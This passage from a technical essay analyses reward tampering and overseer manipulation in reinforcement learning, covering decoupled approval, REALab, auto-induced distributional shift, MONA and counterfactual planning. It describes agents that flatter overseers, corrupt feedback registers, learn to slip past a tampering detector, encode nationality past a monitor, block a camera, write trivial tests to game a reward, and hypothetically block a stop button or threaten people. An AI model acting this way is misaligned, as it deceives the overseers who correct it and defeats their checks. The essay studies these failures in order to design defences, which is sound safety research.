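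In the report example, suppose the overseer's true approval is 1 for a careful report and 0 for a flattering one, and that receiving flattery adds 2 to the next rating the overseer gives. If the agent asks about the report it sends, a careful report earns 1 and a flattering one earns 2. Now suppose the agent instead asks about a report chosen independently of the one it sends, and let p be the probability that it sends flattery. Queries about careful reports then earn 1 + 2p on average and queries about flattering ones earn 2p, so careful reports lead by 1 for any p. They would still lead by 1 if the bonus were 2,000, and the designers don't have to recognise the flattery or work out how the overseer would have felt without it.

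A large bonus does add noise. If the agent tampers half the time for a bonus of 10, the corruption has a standard deviation of 5. Measuring a one-point lead with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 200 ratings of each action.

The guarantee also covers only this update. Ratings averaged over whole policies still reward influence, since a policy that always flatters receives 0 + 2 = 2 and one that is always careful receives 1. Developers who train several copies and keep the one with the highest average rating will keep the flatterer, even though no single update favoured flattery. Uesato and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they note that many training systems combine optimisers that work on different timescales, which makes it hard to determine what the whole system optimises.

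### Corruption that depends on the query

Suppose now that the corruption is c(a, k), so that the same action can affect some ratings more than others. Averaging over the action taken gives each query its own expected bonus,

c̄(k) = Σ_a π(a)c(a, k),

and the expected update becomes

E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c̄(k)∇log π(k)].

The second term equals Σ_k c̄(k)∇π(k). It vanishes if c̄ is the same for all queries, because the probabilities π(k) sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. Otherwise it is generally nonzero, and training favours the actions with the highest δ(k) + c̄(k). The same algebra appears in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which trains language agents by subtracting a reference value from each reward. The subtraction leaves the gradient unchanged if the reference depends only on the preceding history, but adds a term if it also depends on the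 action.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for actions they call *self-aggrandizing*, which raise the ratings the overseer gives when asked about those same actions. An agent might argue in a report to the overseer that the best reports praise their readers. Suppose sending this report adds 10 points to later ratings of reports like it and nothing to other ratings, and that the honest action has a true advantage of 1 point. If the agent sends self-promoting reports with probability p, a query about one gets an expected bonus of 10p points. Training therefore favours self-promotion once p exceeds 0.1.

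The outcome thus depends on where training starts. A policy that begins with 5% self-promotion will tend to unlearn it, while one that begins with 20% will do more and more of it. Uesato and colleagues suspect they could prove a weaker guarantee for agents that rarely choose such actions, but they leave the proof to future work. Developers who start from a model that already flatters often could not rely on that guarantee.

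Decoupling gives no protection when the query itself influences the overseer. If reading the flattering report adds the 2 points, then c̄ is 2 for flattery and 0 for care, whatever the agent sent to anyone else. Flattery gets 2 and care gets 1, as under the ordinary score. This is a more serious objection than self-promotion for overseers whose opinions change as they read, which is the case that motivated path severance.

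Training on human preferences already has this structure. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines the standard method, in which people compare pairs of a model's own outputs and developers train a reward model on their choices. The comparisons record which response was better but not why, so a bias that appears alongside good qualities is rewarded too. In one demonstration, annotators came to prefer the biased responses, and the trained model overused the word "AI". Asking annotators about a separately drawn output would not have helped, because the bias was in the text they judged.

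A *counterfactual oracle*, which Uesato and colleagues cite as a related design, does address this. It is a question-answering system that never learns from an answer a human supervisor has seen. An answer therefore can't earn reward by influencing its reader, but something other than that reader has to score it.

Some query-dependent corruption does little harm. If flattery always makes the overseer give the maximum rating next, the steps on which the agent flatters provide no information, and their expected update is zero. The remaining steps still push the agent in the right direction, so it learns the same thing more slowly, unless it flatters on every step, in which case it learns nothing.

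### When the query follows the action

The proof also needs the two draws to be independent. Suppose instead that the query copies the taken action with probability r and is an independent draw otherwise. Tampering adds a bonus B to any rating, the honest action has an advantage Δ in true approval, and the agent tampers with probability p. The average ratings are

- for a query about tampering: B[r + (1 − r)p]
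- for a query about the honest action: Δ + B(1 − r)p.

The terms with p are equal and cancel, so training favours tampering when

rB > Δ.

With a bonus of 10 and an advantage of 1, the threshold is r = 0.1, so the agent gains nothing from honesty even when nine queries in ten are properly independent. Unlike the threshold for self-promotion, this one does not depend on how often the agent initially tampers. A policy that almost never tampers will therefore still learn to tamper if it tries tampering often enough to learn from it.

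Here r measures agreement beyond chance. Independent draws often agree by chance, which does no harm. A policy that picks the honest action 90% of the time, for example, will draw the same action twice in 82% of steps. But chance agreement makes a faulty implementation hard to spot. If the agent picks each of two actions half the time, independent draws agree in 50% of steps, and draws with r = 0.1 agree in 55%. An auditor would need about 900 steps before that gap reached three standard errors. With a bonus of 100, the dangerous value of r would be 0.01, and the same test would need about 90,000 steps.

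Designers could introduce such a correlation by accident, for instance by using the same random seed to draw the action and the query. Or they might let the agent write a plan, draw both the action and the query from it, and then reinforce the plan together with the query. A plan to tamper would then produce both the tampering and the query that gets the bonus.

### How Q-learning brings the correlation back

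Uesato and colleagues found a case in which an agent still learns to tamper despite two independent draws at every step. They adapted their method to Q-learning, so that each new rating updates the agent's estimate of the queried action's value. The test world has two actions. The honest action has a true approval of 1 and the tampering action has 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating of whichever action the agent asks about.

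This happens because the policy changes during training. While the agent prefers tampering, it both tampers and asks about tampering most of the time, so its queries about tampering receive the bonus. When it prefers honesty, it mostly asks about honesty, and the bonus is absent. The action it takes and the action it asks about are drawn independently given the current policy, but they are correlated over the whole run because the policy influences both.

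Suppose, for example, that the agent tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. Then 90% of its queries about tampering fall in the first half, so the chance that tampering accompanied such a query is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a query about honesty, the chance of tampering is 0.18. The average rating is therefore 8.2 for tampering and 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 for honesty. The changing policy has the same effect as copying the action with probability r = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

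The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides the learning rate for each query by the probability of asking it, so rarer queries move their estimates further. In the example, both halves of training now count equally for both actions, so each estimate includes an average bonus of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The estimates become 6 for honesty and 5 for tampering, which restores honesty's true advantage of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the agent's estimates converge to the differences in true approval, given a finite number of states and actions and a bonus that doesn't depend on the query. The policy-gradient version doesn't need this correction because ∇log π(k) equals ∇π(k)/π(k), which already includes the division.

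They ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the agent favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time.

| Method | Runs favouring honesty |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, query always equals action | 0% |
| Q-learning, decoupled, no correction | 15% |
| Q-learning, decoupled, with correction | 98% |
| Policy gradient, query always equals action | 0% |
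| Policy gradient, decoupled | 95% |

Without the correction, the estimate for honesty typically rose until it overtook the one for tampering, then dropped because the ratings of honest queries lost the bonus once the agent switched to honesty. Starting values that made tampering unlikely often kept the uncorrected version honest. The decoupled policy gradient instead failed because some starting values were so unfavourable that the agent hardly ever tried the honest action.

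A causal diagram of a single step would correctly show no path from the agent's action to the rating that trains it. The incentive comes from the learning process over many steps, which the diagram leaves out.

### Apples, doors and movable blocks

The main test, from 2020, used a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent could physically interfere with its own feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the platform. Ordinary simulators deliver reward through a channel the agent can't touch, but in REALab all feedback passes through *registers*, which are objects in the world. The main kind is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. Moving the "offset" block corrupts the next reading, and moving the "base" block corrupts that reading and every later one.

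In the task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. The best strategy is to collect the small apples before the large one. Uesato and colleagues trained most agents for about 100 million steps, with two random seeds each, and then measured their behaviour over 5,000 episodes. They counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the register ever differed from the number written to it by more than 10.

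| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, with correction | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with untouchable rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

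The baseline agent had nothing to gain from the registers, so its 6% tampering rate reflects accidents such as bumping into a block. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate, but decoupled Q-learning did not. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network stores the estimates. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between seeds for every agent except the standard one, so the effect of decoupling is probably real, though the experiment used only two seeds.

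Most of the drop in tampering came from replacing long-term reward with myopic training on approval, which cut it from 78% to 18% or 26%. Decoupling removed another 12 to 14 percentage points. The agents trained on plain approval gathered apples as intended until they came across a register, which they then threw or carried around. They didn't go looking for registers, because they gave no weight to later bonuses. Decoupling therefore matters most when an agent meets opportunities to tamper on the way to its goal, as happens with any agent whose job is to talk to its overseer.

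Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising tampering directly. They trained a neural network to detect it, subtracted a penalty from the reward, and ended the episode if the detector was more than 50% confident. The detector ended 98% of episodes for a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. The decoupled agents had no detector, and their overseer did not account for tampering.

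The other experiments are less informative about the 3D result. In a second 3D task, all the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the overseer, which they had trained to disapprove of tampering in that task. They also generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% of the return of the overseer's own policy. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in all of them and the ordinary approval version in 35%. But the corruption in those worlds depended only on the state, as the proof requires, so this result mostly confirms the algebra.

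### What an artificial overseer leaves untested

The overseer in the 3D experiments was a neural network trained beforehand on the true rewards. The agent could corrupt the network's ratings as they passed through the register, but its queries could not sway or mislead the network itself. The experiment therefore tests interference with the overseer's message. It does not test influence on the overseer's opinions, which are the usual choice of cut variable. Kumar and colleagues argue that a corrupted register can stand for a corrupted user, since the agent sees the same number in both cases. This holds for a user whose mood shifts all ratings alike, but it doesn't cover a user who is persuaded by the query itself.

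The artificial overseer could also rate untaken actions as easily as taken ones. A person has to imagine what would have happened, which Uesato and colleagues expect to make decoupled feedback harder to give. Mistakes about what would have happened are a problem for the method because they depend on the query. If people overrate impressive-sounding actions whose results they have never had to live with, that error is part of c̄(k) and does not cancel. Decoupled approval thus avoids the need to simulate an uninfluenced overseer, but the overseer has to simulate the consequences of the agent's actions.

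The experimenters also simplified the setup by passing the agent's observations directly to the overseer, because registers hold too little data for images. A real agent might tamper with what the overseer sees as well as with its feedback, for example by choosing which files the overseer reads. The query did pass through a register, and an agent that moved it could have made the overseer rate a different action from the one that received the credit. Such errors would vary from query to query. Uesato and colleagues accept that their 3D world does not strictly satisfy the assumption behind the proof, so the low tampering rates suggest that some violations are tolerable.

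### Later relatives

Decoupled approval still seems to have no published test with human overseers or language models. The closest later experiments change the source of the approval and do not use an independent query. *MONA* describes decoupled approval as similar in spirit but dependent on stronger assumptions, and tests a related idea with a language model that processes loan applications. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewrite. When the researchers rated each rewrite by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the model learned to hint at nationality through the rewrite's tone, and the frozen copy acted on the hints. Freezing the copy prevented the model from coordinating with its later self, but the hints were in the text being evaluated, so an independent query would not have removed their influence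 either.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced a perfect overseer with classifiers learned from data, in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to score twice. The best run with a learned overseer showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes the result to too little optimisation. An agent that seldom finishes the task has also had little chance to find a cheat.

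*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a different defence on the reward side, which checks feedback before the agent learns from it. When a reward looks surprising, the agent forecasts two short training runs, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both resulting policies by its current estimate of value and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In a version of Everitt and colleagues' world of rocks and diamonds where a switch inflates the reward for rocks, the agent rejected the experiences that would have taught it to push rocks.

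Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds each, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It doesn't require the corruption to be equal for all actions, so in principle it could reject a self-promotion bonus that decoupling would not remove. But it needs initial data free of cheating and a reasonably accurate estimate of value. If that estimate is never off by more than ε, accepting an experience lowers true performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. In a world where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only after the researchers gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket did not affect.

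## Short-sighted training that still learns long-run influence

In the 3D apple world, myopic training reduced tampering far more than decoupling did. A myopic agent gets no reward today for making the overseer more lenient next month, so it should never learn to do so. But if the overseer does become more lenient, next month's reports still score higher. Myopic training only keeps that gain out of the update for the action that caused it, and some learning algorithms let the gain reinforce the action anyway.

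Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration that short-sighted training can still teach long-run influence in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, if a news site drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, its predictions become more accurate even though its predictor hasn't improved. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted. Statisticians now study them under the name *performative prediction*. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends that theory to populations that change partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons, as most overseers do.

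### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the agent's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

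On the news site, an incentive to drive readers away exists whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. A myopic algorithm gets no feedback on how its choices change the readership, so the incentive is hidden from it. Comparing several algorithms after weeks of use reveals the incentive, because their results by then reflect those changes. Even then, the algorithms might not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive readers away.

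Myopic training thus hides an incentive from the learner without removing it. Changing only the learning algorithm, while keeping the same data and reward, may reveal it. This is hard to detect in a realistic system, because a learner that ignores an incentive may just have trained too little. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

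### A prisoner's dilemma against an earlier self

In the main test, the agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its "opponent" is its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2, so the long-run incentive favours cooperation. A myopic agent should defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

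The game has the same reward structure as the report example, with the harmless-sounding "cooperate" standing for "flatter". If we double every reward and add 2, the entries become 1, 0, 3 and 2, which are the report scores when leniency arrives one report late. Flattering lowers the current report's quality by 1 point and adds 2 points to the next report's score. For example, a careful report scores 1 + 2 = 3 if the previous report softened the overseer.

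Krueger and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy-gradient learner with a discount factor of zero. It learned to defect, as intended.

### Selection over longer periods

They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The learners were as myopic as before, and the outer loop ranked them by their reward on the last step of the interval.

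On that step, a learner that cooperates with probability c, and whose policy has barely changed since the step before, earns on average

c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2.

The first term is the benefit of a learner's own earlier cooperation. The myopic updates push c down, while the outer loop copies the learners with high c. With large populations and short intervals, the outer loop often had the stronger effect. Shorter intervals allow more rounds of selection, and a larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate.

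A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner had to predict two random numbers, both with mean zero, so the best predictions were zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removed the first number's variance, σ², at the next step, making it easier to predict. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the squared error each time, so it lowers the long-run error if σ² exceeds 0.25. Plain gradient descent learned to predict zero, while large populations with an outer loop often learned the false prediction.

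Population-based training produced cooperation even with T = 1, although one would expect an outer loop to reward long-run effects only if its interval is longer than a single step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. At the next step the second agent earns 1/2, but the first gets −1/2 because of its own earlier defection. If we follow the example further, both defectors soon have the lowest rewards, and copies of the cooperators replace them. Each reward covers a single step, but it depends partly on what the agent did the step before, and an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated then too.

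To separate the effect of this correlation from that of the longer horizon, the researchers tried an outer loop that used a policy gradient to maximise total reward over T steps. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. A longer horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, but it does not explain the result at T = 1.

Developers can create an outer loop without coding one if they choose between trained versions of an agent. Suppose they train a careful version and a flattering version, give each its own overseers for n reports, and keep the version with the higher total score. If flattery makes overseers lenient only from the next report onward, the careful version scores n and the flattering one scores 2(n − 1). The developers then keep the flattering version whenever n is greater than 2, even though both versions were trained myopically.

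Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training in the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later reused. With 20 recommenders and an interval of ten steps, the training made recommendations accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Since accurate recommendations cause drift anyway, the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. The training increased drift only among recommenders above 60% accuracy and reduced it among those below. Weak recommenders apparently couldn't exploit the incentive, so testing a weak system may give false reassurance about a stronger one.

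### Credit for an earlier self's choices

Q-learning can fail the test with no outer loop at all. The Q-learner in this experiment kept an average of the rewards it had received for each action. It usually took the action with the higher average, and 10% of the time it picked at random. The averages ignore the state in which the agent acted. Suppose that, over the whole record, the previous action matches the present one with probability q. The two averages are then

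cooperate: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−1) = q − 1

defect: q × (−1/2) + (1 − q) × (1/2) = 1/2 − q.

Cooperation looks better when q − 1 > 1/2 − q, which means q > 3/4.

A fixed policy cannot produce this result. If the agent cooperates 95% of the time, independently at each step, then 95% of its cooperative actions and 95% of its defections follow cooperation. The averages are −0.05 and 0.45, and defection keeps its true lead of 1/2. The trouble comes from averaging over periods with different policies. A random pick selects the preferred action half the time, so with 10% exploration the agent takes that action in 95% of steps. If it preferred cooperation for half the record and defection for the other half,

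q = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

The averages are now −0.095 for cooperation and −0.405 for defection, so cooperation leads by 0.31. The agent mostly cooperated when an earlier version of itself had already cooperated, so the average for cooperation includes the benefit of that earlier choice as if the present action had produced it. The same correlation made decoupled Q-learning fail without the correction.

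In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, it did so in ten. Both averages in the cooperating runs hovered around −0.07, and the reward table lets us check that this fits. An average of −0.07 for cooperation means that 7% of cooperative actions followed a defection. The same average for defection means that 43% of defections followed cooperation. Over a long run, switches in the two directions must be equally common, so the overall rate of cooperation c satisfies

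0.07c = 0.43(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.86.

The near-tie persists because the two averages change at different speeds. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional defections earn 1/2 each, and the average for defection rises until it exceeds the average for cooperation. The agent then defects repeatedly, and because its earlier defections reduce its later rewards, it earns −1/2 and the average for defection drops. It rarely cooperates during this time, so the average for cooperation stays high and the agent returns to cooperating. Cooperation persisted even when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

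However, the agents needed a favourable start. Krueger and colleagues gave them an invented memory of defecting after a defection and made the first state cooperative. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that the leak is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would occur in practice. They also did not prove that the cooperation would last forever, and in theory a learner may never settle. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions, and proves that in some of them a reinforcement learner normally cannot converge to any policy.

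Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a similar cycle between two Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma. Neither was designed to reward or punish the other, but their shared history linked their estimates. Economists worry about this because pricing algorithms could keep prices high without anyone intending it. Two agents that write for the same overseer might likewise sustain each other's flattery if each benefits from the leniency the other creates.

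Banchio and Mantegazza trace the problem to updating an action's estimate only when the algorithm takes that action. They prove that algorithms that update every estimate at the same speed avoid the cycle. The importance-sampling correction from decoupled approval has a similar effect. If both halves of the example's record count equally for each action, cooperation averages −0.5 and defection averages 0, so defection regains its lead of 1/2.

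### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues originally proposed context swapping as a remedy for both mechanisms. N learners rotate through N copies of the environment, so when one cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. If N is larger than the outer loop's interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

Swapping worked well in the simple tests. It brought cooperation close to the level without an outer loop, although groups of ten learners with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learner ended up mostly cooperating.

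In the recommender simulation, swapping had no clear effect on the speed or extent of the drift when the researchers combined it with population-based training. Without that training, swapping mainly slowed the recommenders' learning. The copies of the environment began with the same users but diverged, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. Human overseers differ from the start, so swapping them would cause the same difficulty. An agent that needs to know its overseer's subject or past instructions would also lose that knowledge at every swap.

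### Foresight from the overseer

Purely myopic agents are of limited use, because many worthwhile actions pay off only later. MONA, short for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, has the overseer supply the missing foresight. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the rewards the agent actually goes on to collect. MONA's overseer has to estimate r_A without seeing what the action led to.

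When leniency arrives one report late, MONA does not reward the agent for it unless the overseer considers leniency a useful result. But *MONA* states that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a rater expect good results. In the original report example, where flattery makes the reader lenient at once, the flattering report would still win by 2 to 1.

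MONA is aimed at *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved high return. In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored by the share of those tests it passed. They rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem well. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for passing the tests reinforced both the code and the choice of tests under ordinary reinforcement learning, and only the code under MONA.

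After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later it began writing programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests, and this held across ten random seeds.

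The reward for test-writing ignores coverage, so ten copies of one correct test score about as well as ten different correct tests. MONA therefore favored neither, and the model kept writing varied tests as it had before training. The experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve, but its tests were reasonable from the start. If a model had already been writing trivial tests, MONA would have done little to change that.

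A second experiment used the same loan task as the frozen-copy test, with simulated applications. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, while an applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summary. The model earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 by describing the same facts more harshly for one nationality, which the monitor didn't detect. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and did not use nationality.

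The third experiment used a four-by-four grid. The agent got a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, but the episode ended if a camera saw it do this. If the agent first blocked the camera with one box, it could push both boxes in. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01 and an episode lasted at most 50 steps, so the second box added more reward than the extra steps could take away. In results that Heath extracted from the original data, an ordinary agent with a neural network blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never did this, and it nearly always pushed in a single box as intended.

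The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised in this world. Longer horizons made cheating more common, but when approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When they started from a policy that always cheated, MONA training removed the cheating about as quickly as it had taught the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, since the agent had already discovered how to cheat.

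### When approval comes from results

If the overseer waits for the results and sets r_A to the sum of the rewards the agent later collects, MONA's objective becomes that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Including only part of those later rewards can also bring the influence back. If approval includes a fraction w of the bonus that the next report actually receives, flattery adds 2w through approval and loses 1 in quality. It therefore scores higher once w exceeds one half, even though each update is still entirely myopic.

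*MONA* ranks six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if they finished the task alone. This is also the most restrictive, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have carried out. In the second, which the researchers expect to be the right choice most often, the overseer predicts the action's value assuming the agent will continue.

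An overseer can also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but this may bring the influence back. Traders who notice that a loan summary hints at nationality will predict a high reward and have no reason to explain why. The overseer would then approve the hint without understanding it.

The remaining options use outcomes. The overseer can complete the task in a simulator, let the agent complete it there, or let the agent complete it in the real world. The last option recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer completes the task, the agent can still gain by nudging the overseer towards certain actions, much as the loan model influenced its frozen copy.

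*MONA* expects safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes, but leaves it to others to map where it fails. Heath's follow-up, where the agent with a learned overseer neither cheated nor did much of the task, is a small first attempt. Its approval signal is the estimated probability of intended behaviour minus the estimated probability of cheating, each produced by a separate classifier. Heath acknowledges that this signal may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. The classifiers also had to learn from labelled examples of cheating, so the design gives up part of MONA's main attraction, which is that it should work when the overseer can't recognise cheating.

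Even well-constructed approval does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. In a post about the method, the *MONA* researchers note that a model might reason about its own goals and take a step that commits its later selves to them, even though its training does not reward this. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes the time horizon a model considers when it makes predictions from the horizon over which it values results. A discount factor of zero does not determine either horizon inside the model. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) finds that feedback on only one part of a model's output can also change the parts that the feedback does not evaluate.

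## Cutting the path in the planner

Training shapes an agent's reasoning only indirectly. Designers who write the planning step have more control, because they can remove the path through the overseer from the model the agent uses to compare its options. Holtman developed this into a general method in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021).

### The learning world and the planning world

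Holtman describes each agent with two causal diagrams. The *learning world* is where the agent really acts. Its dynamics S give the probability of each next state, and the agent records the states and actions it has seen there. A learning system fits a prediction function L to this record, aiming only to bring L close to S. The *planning world* is a model that the agent builds afresh at every step. It starts from the current state, uses L to predict what follows, and assigns a reward to each predicted step. The agent finds the policy that would earn the most reward in the planning world, then takes that policy's first action in the learning world.

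Ordinary planning uses the best available forecast as its planning world, but in *counterfactual planning* the designers make that world inaccurate on purpose. They delete or reroute an arrow on every path from the agent's action through the cut variable to a reward.

In the earlier example of cat and panda posts, the learned function includes the fact that one click on a panda post leads to clicks on all the later ones. In an unedited planning world, this effect makes five panda posts worth 2 clicks. The edited world holds the reader's opinion where it is now, so the panda posts are worth only 0.66 clicks, less than the 0.97 for cats, and the severed planner shows cats.

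Suppose, though, that the site has no cat post for the first slot, and the reader clicks on a panda post. The next planning world starts from the reader's new opinion. Four more panda posts are now worth 4 clicks and four cat posts about 0.94, so the planner shows pandas from then on, even though it would not have shown the first panda post in order to change the reader's opinion.

Holtman considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that its planning world is false and act on the truth instead. His example is an agent with a stop button that has no effect in the planning world. According to the objection, a clever agent should disable the button because the button could keep it from getting reward. Holtman replies that this argument confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward, and the real one copies its actions. Better learning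 brings L closer to S, but it doesn't restore an arrow that the designers deleted. The reply is convincing for a program that really has this structure.

### An agent with an input terminal

Holtman's main example is an agent whose owners can replace its reward function through a terminal, because they are unlikely to get it right on the first attempt. The cut variable is the signal from the terminal. In one step, the agent can either make ten paperclips, which gives a reward of 10, or type in a new reward function that gives 10^10000 at every later step. An unedited planner would type in the new function, and would even start a fight over the terminal that it had a 1% chance of winning, because the reward is so large.

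In the edited planning world, the reward function currently on the terminal determines all future rewards. Making paperclips earns 10 in the first step and typing earns 0, while later steps earn the same reward either way, so the agent makes paperclips. It also accepts corrections, because if the owners type in a new reward function tomorrow, tomorrow's planning world will start from that one.

The cut covers only the signal. The metal in the terminal is part of the rest of the state, so the agent may still have reason to use it for paperclips. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and providing a cheaper supply of scrap metal.

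People's reactions are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent with the stop button considers threatening people until they help it make paperclips. Pressing the button does nothing in the planning world, but L correctly predicts that people give in more readily when they can't reach the button, so the agent gains by blocking it before making threats. The designers cut the path from the button to the agent's shutdown but left the path through people's confidence that they can stop the agent. Similarly, a planner that holds an overseer's marks fixed can still gain from making the overseer easier to pressure, if the overseer also supplies data or approves budgets.

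A planner might also build a helper agent. Holtman points out that an agent with interlocks has no reason to copy them into a second agent that it builds to raise its score, and he considers the problem of stopping such agents unsolved. Likewise, a planner whose path has been cut has no reason to cut the path in its helper. The helper could then manipulate the real overseer for its own purposes, and the planner's calculation would be the same whether or not it did.

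### Planning with today's reward function

Another kind of planner predicts future states at each step and scores them all with the agent's current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call agents that plan this way *current-reward-function agents* and trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. Such an agent can't raise its score merely by changing its future reward function to give higher rewards.

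Tomorrow's reward function does decide what the agent will do tomorrow, however, and the designers have to choose whether the plan allows for this. If it does, a path remains:

action → later reward function → later action → later state → today's reward.

In the world of rocks and diamonds, the program at first rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, and the user reverses this if the agent walks past. Suppose, for illustration, that ten steps remain, a rock in the goal area earns 1 per step, a diamond there earns −1 per step, and a detour around the user takes two steps. The version that considers future changes predicts that, once corrected, it will put a diamond in the goal area. Under the current program that is worth −10, so it takes the detour and gets 8. The version that ignores future changes plans as if it will keep collecting rocks. It expects 10 from the direct route and 8 from the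 detour, so it walks past the user.

Everitt and colleagues reach the same result in their grid world. The first version avoids the user, leaves the switches alone and gathers rocks. The second also leaves the switches alone, but it meets the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. It succeeds partly because the user stands right next to its starting square. An indifferent agent neither avoids nor seeks correction, so if the user had been in a far corner, it could have gathered rocks to the end.

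Under the earlier assumptions about what the reward function can affect, the first version's only motive regarding the reward function is to preserve it. This helps if the main danger is an accident or an intruder. The second version is better for an overseer who expects to change their mind. Developers may end up with either version without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes, because it values the next state by the best action available there. Some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm that uses the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally consider them.

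### Drawing the cut variable and the outcome separately

The planners so far take the assumed value of Z from the present. The formula that Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* takes it from the agent's own behaviour. Let d and d′ be two probability distributions over actions. Draw an action A from d and let it determine Z. Then draw a second action A′ from d′, and let the outcome C follow from A′ together with the Z already drawn:

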